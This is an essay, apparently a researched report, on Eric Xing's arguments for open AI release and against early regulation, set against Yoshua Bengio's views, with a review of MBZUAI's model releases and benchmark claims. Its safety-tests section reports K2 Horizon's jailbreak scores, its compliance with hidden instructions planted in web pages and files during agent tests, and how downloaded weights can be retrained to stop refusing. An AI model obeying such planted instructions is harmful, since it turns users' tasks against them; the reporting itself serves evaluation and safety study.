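He also thinks it is too early for rigid laws, because nobody yet knows where the technology is going. He would have scientists collect data, predict the technology's course and put a checkpoint ahead of it. He compared AI to the printing press. Western Europe fought over religion for about a hundred years before it learned to live with printed books, he said, while regions that banned the press fell behind. He was optimistic that adapting to AI would take less time and lead to fewer deaths.

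At Davos, Harari drew the opposite lesson from history. He said nobody in the early nineteenth century knew how to build a good industrial society, and it took 200 years and terrible wars to find out. He wanted a way to correct mistakes before they became permanent. In both examples, societies recovered from a new technology after great harm. Waiting for more data is sensible only if people survive the first big mistake and can learn from it.

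This disagreement about timing also explains why Xing rejected the 2023 pause letter. In The Buzz Business' *AI for a greener tomorrow* (2023, first published in Fortune magazine), he says "anxiety and fear" drove the letter rather than any factual risk. He argues that research on health and climate should speed up and that regulation should treat academic research differently from deployment. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four experts whose work the letter cited also objected to it.

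But Xing was arguing against something broader than the letter proposed. The pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and most of the research he wanted to protect involved much weaker systems. His own example of MBZUAI's work was Vicuna, a chatbot that cost a few hundred dollars to train. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, told Sharma (2025) that the letter didn't ban AI research and was meant to let regulation catch up. Both men wanted regulation, but Russell wanted companies to slow down until it existed, while Xing wanted them to carry on as it developed.

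Xing's position on international rules is less settled. He told Krietzberg that a global agreement was "absolutely achievable", but he also said that no one can stop countries such as China from doing what they want, and that the best defence is therefore to build better AI.

At Davos, Xing argued for accepting risk because people adapt to new inventions by using them, much as a population lives with a virus and becomes stronger. "There are some risks, some casualties," he said, but society as a whole evolves. He had told Krietzberg much the same about misinformation, and warned that a society that avoided every danger would be weak against an enemy that hadn't.

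This is partly true, since people learn to recognise scams by seeing them. But a population can grow stronger only if most of it survives, so the comparison works only if the worst outcome doesn't happen. It also leaves out who would be harmed and whether they agreed to the risk. And people don't always choose to live with a virus, as the eradication of smallpox shows. In his op-ed, Xing had listed Covid-19 among the truly frightening threats. A few minutes after praising coexistence with viruses, he told Bengio that viruses were dangerous because no checkpoint stops them.

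### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026) reports that a former Google DeepMind employee gave a similar warning on 14 September. The next day Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘We’re Losing Control,’ AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns* (2026). Fortune links the public reaction partly to the Hugging Face incident, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong.

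Xing does not appear to have replied in public. His most recent known statements on AI are from April and May 2026, before the summer's incidents. The April interview, which MBZUAI summarised, was mainly about world models.

His op-ed suggests part of an answer, because in it he accused people who warn of extinction of ignoring "the obligation of scientific proof". A resignation shows that someone is worried, but it doesn't prove that the worry is justified. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that its next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Boeing could base such a figure on tests and accident records, but estimates of the chance of extinction from AI rest mostly on judgement.

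However, Xing also complained in the op-ed that influencers and famous names were drowning out "real researchers and innovators at the cutting edge". That complaint is harder to make about Coxon, who had worked at one of the companies building the most advanced models.

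## Why Xing favours open release, and what his university publishes

### His case for openness

At Davos, Xing called open source "almost like a responsibility or a natural style" of doing AI research and said it wasn't really a goal, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He told Krietzberg that no science develops well in secret. Someone who has only a model's weights can use and adapt it, but must wait for its maker to produce the next version. LLM360, a project at MBZUAI, therefore publishes code and training checkpoints along with the weights, so that other researchers can reproduce its results, "good and bad".

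He also doubts that secrecy makes a technology safer. He says that secrets get out eventually, and that a bad actor who can't get one model will find what they need elsewhere. He also says that more people understand an open model and can help contain any harm it does. He compares this to driving a Mercedes, which feels safer to him because any garage can repair it. The comparison works better for accidents than for misuse, because a criminal who is using a model to write malicious software won't install a safety patch. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, either, the way Mercedes can recall a faulty car.

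His next argument is about competition. He asked the Davos audience whether a single carmaker would make them feel safer than 10 or 100 would, and he reminded Krietzberg that the US government broke up Rockefeller's oil company. These are good arguments against monopoly, but companies can compete without being open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely without releasing the weights of their best models. Openness matters more to those who couldn't otherwise take part, such as the startups and universities Xing also mentions.

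Xing told Goldman that open source "applies pressure on closed systems" and gives countries outside the United States and China access to advanced tools. Choi made a similar argument at Davos. When Thompson asked whether a closed Korean model would satisfy her, she said that people could choose, but that she supported open source "for the time being" because good models cost so much to build. MBZUAI has itself benefited from open release, since it built PAN on two of Alibaba's open-weight models.

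Xing told Krietzberg that openness had helped keep the United States ahead in information technology for decades, and gave the Linux operating system as an example. This doesn't contradict what he told Goldman, because a country can lead by giving technology away. But he recommends openness both as a way for America to stay ahead and as a way for other countries to depend less on America.

### The charge against Big Tech

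In his 2023 op-ed, Xing wrote that the regulation people were pushing for at the time of the Bletchley Park summit was "designed to undermine the open-source AI community", not to prevent existential risks. He said this community threatened the profits of big technology companies. He gave no evidence of this motive, and didn't name a bill or a company, or quote anyone who had helped to write the rules.

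He also made a more modest and more defensible claim, that over-regulation raises the cost of developing AI and so benefits a few rich companies. A million-dollar safety audit would be trivial for Google but could ruin a startup. However, a rule can have that effect without anyone intending it, and MBZUAI, which is government-backed, could afford the audit. The charge also fits Bengio poorly, since he says he has promoted open source all his life.

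The companies did later take different sides. Sweezy (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* that Nvidia launched the alliance with Microsoft, IBM and Dell in July 2026 to build open tools for defending against attacks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in closed models, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open ones, because people need chips to run them. This is not evidence of who designed the 2023 proposals, or why.

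### Bengio's threshold

Bengio told the Davos panel that today's open models are "net positive" because they help with safety and spread access to AI. His objection is about later models. He asked the audience to imagine that a biologist knows the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the people on the planet. He said the biologist obviously shouldn't publish it. If AI keeps improving, he argued, some model will eventually be able to generate such a sequence, and publishing that model would be at least as dangerous as publishing the sequence. Some people would use it to destroy their enemies, and others are "crazy".

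He doesn't want one company or government to control such a model either. He would allow a few of these systems, "not just one", and divide the power over them. He thinks countries could arrange this by treaty, as they have for nuclear weapons, and he gave the European Union as another example of shared power. He wants countries to start planning before anyone builds the model. His proposal requires governments that distrust each other to reach an agreement and keep it, and he didn't explain how to bring that about.

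Xing replied with his safety-checkpoint argument, that a virus is hard to make even for someone with the instructions. He did not say what he would do if the checkpoints proved too weak, and he appears never to have named a capability that would make him keep a model private. But he has accepted that his case for openness has limits. At Davos he said it assumes that the technology is "not something that you really want to get rid of". A model that could design a pandemic virus would also seem to fall under the exception he allows for research with grave, measurable risks.

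Their disagreement therefore depends partly on Xing's claim that closing a model doesn't stop misuse. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* how long closing models delays their misuse in cybersecurity. If a closed model becomes good at attacking computer networks, criminals can expect to download a similar one about half a year later. Xing is right that this doesn't prevent misuse, but the delay is useful because software companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws in their software first. Half a year would help much less against a new virus, since even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public.

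A recent case partly supports both Xing and Bengio. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that the two companies' unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Since both companies found such weaknesses, Xing has reason to think that secrets of this kind don't last. But both are withholding their methods and have brought forward their own move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. Like Bengio's biologist, they decided that some knowledge shouldn't be public while people are still exposed to it.

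### What MBZUAI has published

MBZUAI has published more with its language models than most developers do, but not consistently.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, but not the training data |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360) | December 2023 | 7 billion each | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints |
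| K2 | May 2024 | 65 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights and code, but not the data behind its base model |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Weights, data and code |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | Six models, 0.9 to 375 billion | Apache 2.0, with one dataset under CC BY 4.0 | Weights at launch and most of the rest by November |

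Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model, and it doesn't forbid any particular use.

K2 Think was a step back in transparency from K2, although MBZUAI's launch statement for K2 Horizon (2026) describes steady progress from K2 through K2 Think to the present. The team built K2 Think on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model whose training data Alibaba has not published, so nobody outside Alibaba could trace all of K2 Think's behaviour to a source. The second version of K2 Think started from MBZUAI's own K2-V2, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry. MBZUAI's *K2* (2026) describes K2-V2 as designed to be "fully inspectable".

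K2 Horizon came out on 3 September 2026. Xing told Reuters that the release included the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). He wanted it to be "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". When Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked the next day, the weights were available under the promised licence, but the links to the training data led to an access error. The download page for the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, stated that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". (IFM is the Institute of Foundation Models.)

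The institute mostly kept this promise. Its November paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories, logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of data. All of the data comes from the first and longest stage of training, in which the models learn general knowledge and language. For the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and work as an agent, the institute published the programs that generate the data but not the data itself. Outside researchers can run these programs but may not get exactly the examples the models learned from.

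Few people will be able to repeat the whole process because, as tbreak points out, reproducing a large model still takes substantial computing resources. In practice, most researchers will benefit from being able to study particular parts of it. For example, four of the six models were trained on the same text by the same method, so a researcher can test what changes when only the model's size changes.

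### Checking K2 Think's results

Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, says in MBZUAI's launch statement that developers can "verify every claim we make along the way". K2 Think is a good test of this argument because its makers made large claims about it. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that this small model did better at mathematics than every other open model in the comparison, including some many times its size.

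Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). They objected, among other things, that the training data contained many of the problems in the largest of the four mathematics tests. A model trained on a problem may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. The researchers could discover the overlap only because the data was public, which is the best evidence in the dispute for Xing's view that openness makes research more reliable. But the overlap also shows that publishing data doesn't guarantee that the developers have checked it.

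A reader could find further reasons for doubt in the paper's figures, without any training data. K2 Think's overall mathematics score is 68.0, against 67.2 for the larger GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But 173 of the 263 questions behind that score come from that one large test, where K2 Think did best relative to the other open models. If each of the four tests counts equally, GPT-OSS 120B averages 78.5 and K2 Think 76.6.

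The comparison also favoured K2 Think, which first made a plan, then produced three answers to each question and chose the best, while the paper scored the other models on single answers. Without the plan and the extra answers, its pooled score falls to 63.6, below the 65.8 of an Nvidia model of the same size. This is a legitimate way to run a model, but the paper compares a whole system with single models.

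The coding results contain a clear mistake. The text claims that K2 Think has a big lead over the smaller GPT-OSS 20B on one test, and gives GPT-OSS 20B's score as 42.2. In the table, GPT-OSS 20B scores 73.2 and K2 Think scores 64.0.

### Safety tests

The K2 Think team tested the model's safety before publishing it and reported both good and bad results. The model scored 0.75 overall on a scale where 1 is safest. It scored 0.99 for refusing one set of harmful questions but only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The team said it was working to improve the version it ran for the public. Such improvements protect users of MBZUAI's service but don't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

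K2 Horizon went through much larger tests. In conversation, the biggest model scored 0.976 for refusing harmful requests and 0.76 on cyberattacks, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison with K2 Think. The institute also reports that the new model is worse than K2-V2 at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. It scored 0.918, down from 0.967, though it turns down fewer harmless requests.

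K2 Horizon did worse as an agent with a browser, files and code. The institute gave it 254 malicious tasks, and it fully refused 46.9% of them, the lowest share of the four models compared. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused 62.2%. K2 Horizon gave usable help towards the harmful goal in about 42% of the tasks, almost the same share as DeepSeek's model. In 40 of the tasks, the user's request was harmless but a web page or file contained hidden instructions to do harm. K2 Horizon fully refused in only one of those.

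These tests are useful to a company that wants to run the model for its customers, but much less useful for deciding whether to publish it. The conversation tests assume an attacker who can only type into an ordinary chat window, whereas someone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The risk of publishing therefore depends on how much harm the model could do if it always cooperated, which neither set of tests measures. For example, a test for Bengio's threshold would measure whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus after its refusals had been removed. Without such a test, MBZUAI might cross the threshold and not know it.

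That possibility matters more as the models improve. K2 Horizon scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). IFM's own comparison puts GLM-5.2, which anyone can also download, ahead of K2 Horizon on most tests. An attacker can already choose the better model, so publishing K2 Horizon probably adds little risk. That argument would not hold if MBZUAI's model were the best available.

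### Xing's influence and Abu Dhabi's

MBZUAI does not appear to have a public policy on when to release a model. The nearest thing to a written standard is the "LLM360 definition of open source", which the K2 Horizon paper follows. It covers how much to publish with a model, but not whether some models should stay private.

Xing has plenty of power over what the university publishes. He runs it, founded IFM, and is one of the two contacts named on the K2 Horizon paper. The university's releases also closely follow his arguments. When he spoke to Krietzberg, he was already praising LLM360 for going further than Meta's open-weight Llama models, and at the launch of K2 Horizon he said, "Open source is much more than open weights", as tbreak reports.

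But another president might well have released open weights too, since Abu Dhabi was publishing models before most of this happened. The Technology Innovation Institute, a separate government laboratory, released the weights of its Falcon 40B model in May 2023, three months before Jais and seven months before LLM360's first models. G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and Peng Xiao, its chief executive and an MBZUAI trustee, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

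The government has reason to support this because a small country can win users and goodwill abroad by giving away a good model. In its launch statement, MBZUAI says K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI. Full openness also lets the university claim the largest fully open release in history, which sets it apart even though it can't claim the best open-weight model.

The safety tests also reflect national concerns. The institute wrote a set of harmful requests about UAE government bodies, royal-family members and critical infrastructure, and K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of them. It also tested the model's knowledge of the country's leaders with questions from a proprietary database, an exception in an otherwise open release. Any country might want tests that fit its own circumstances. The institute also tested whether the model would discuss controversial questions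 about the UAE. K2 Horizon declined 12% of those, compared with 29.5% for K2-V2.

Openness is a less convincing answer to American worries about chips and China, though Xing has used it as one. Published code and logs can show what the university trained, which helps against suspicion of secret projects, but not who else used the chips. Open release also makes it easier for American-made chips to end up helping Chinese developers, because Chinese laboratories can download K2 Horizon as freely as American ones.

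Xing's own influence is clearest in what MBZUAI publishes beyond the weights. The UAE's interest in soft power can explain why it releases a model for free, but most users only want to run the model, and few governments would notice if the training logs were missing. The checkpoints and data are useful mainly to researchers, and LLM360 was publishing them in 2023, when its models were small and brought the UAE little prestige. That looks more like the choice of a scientist who wants others to be able to repeat the work.
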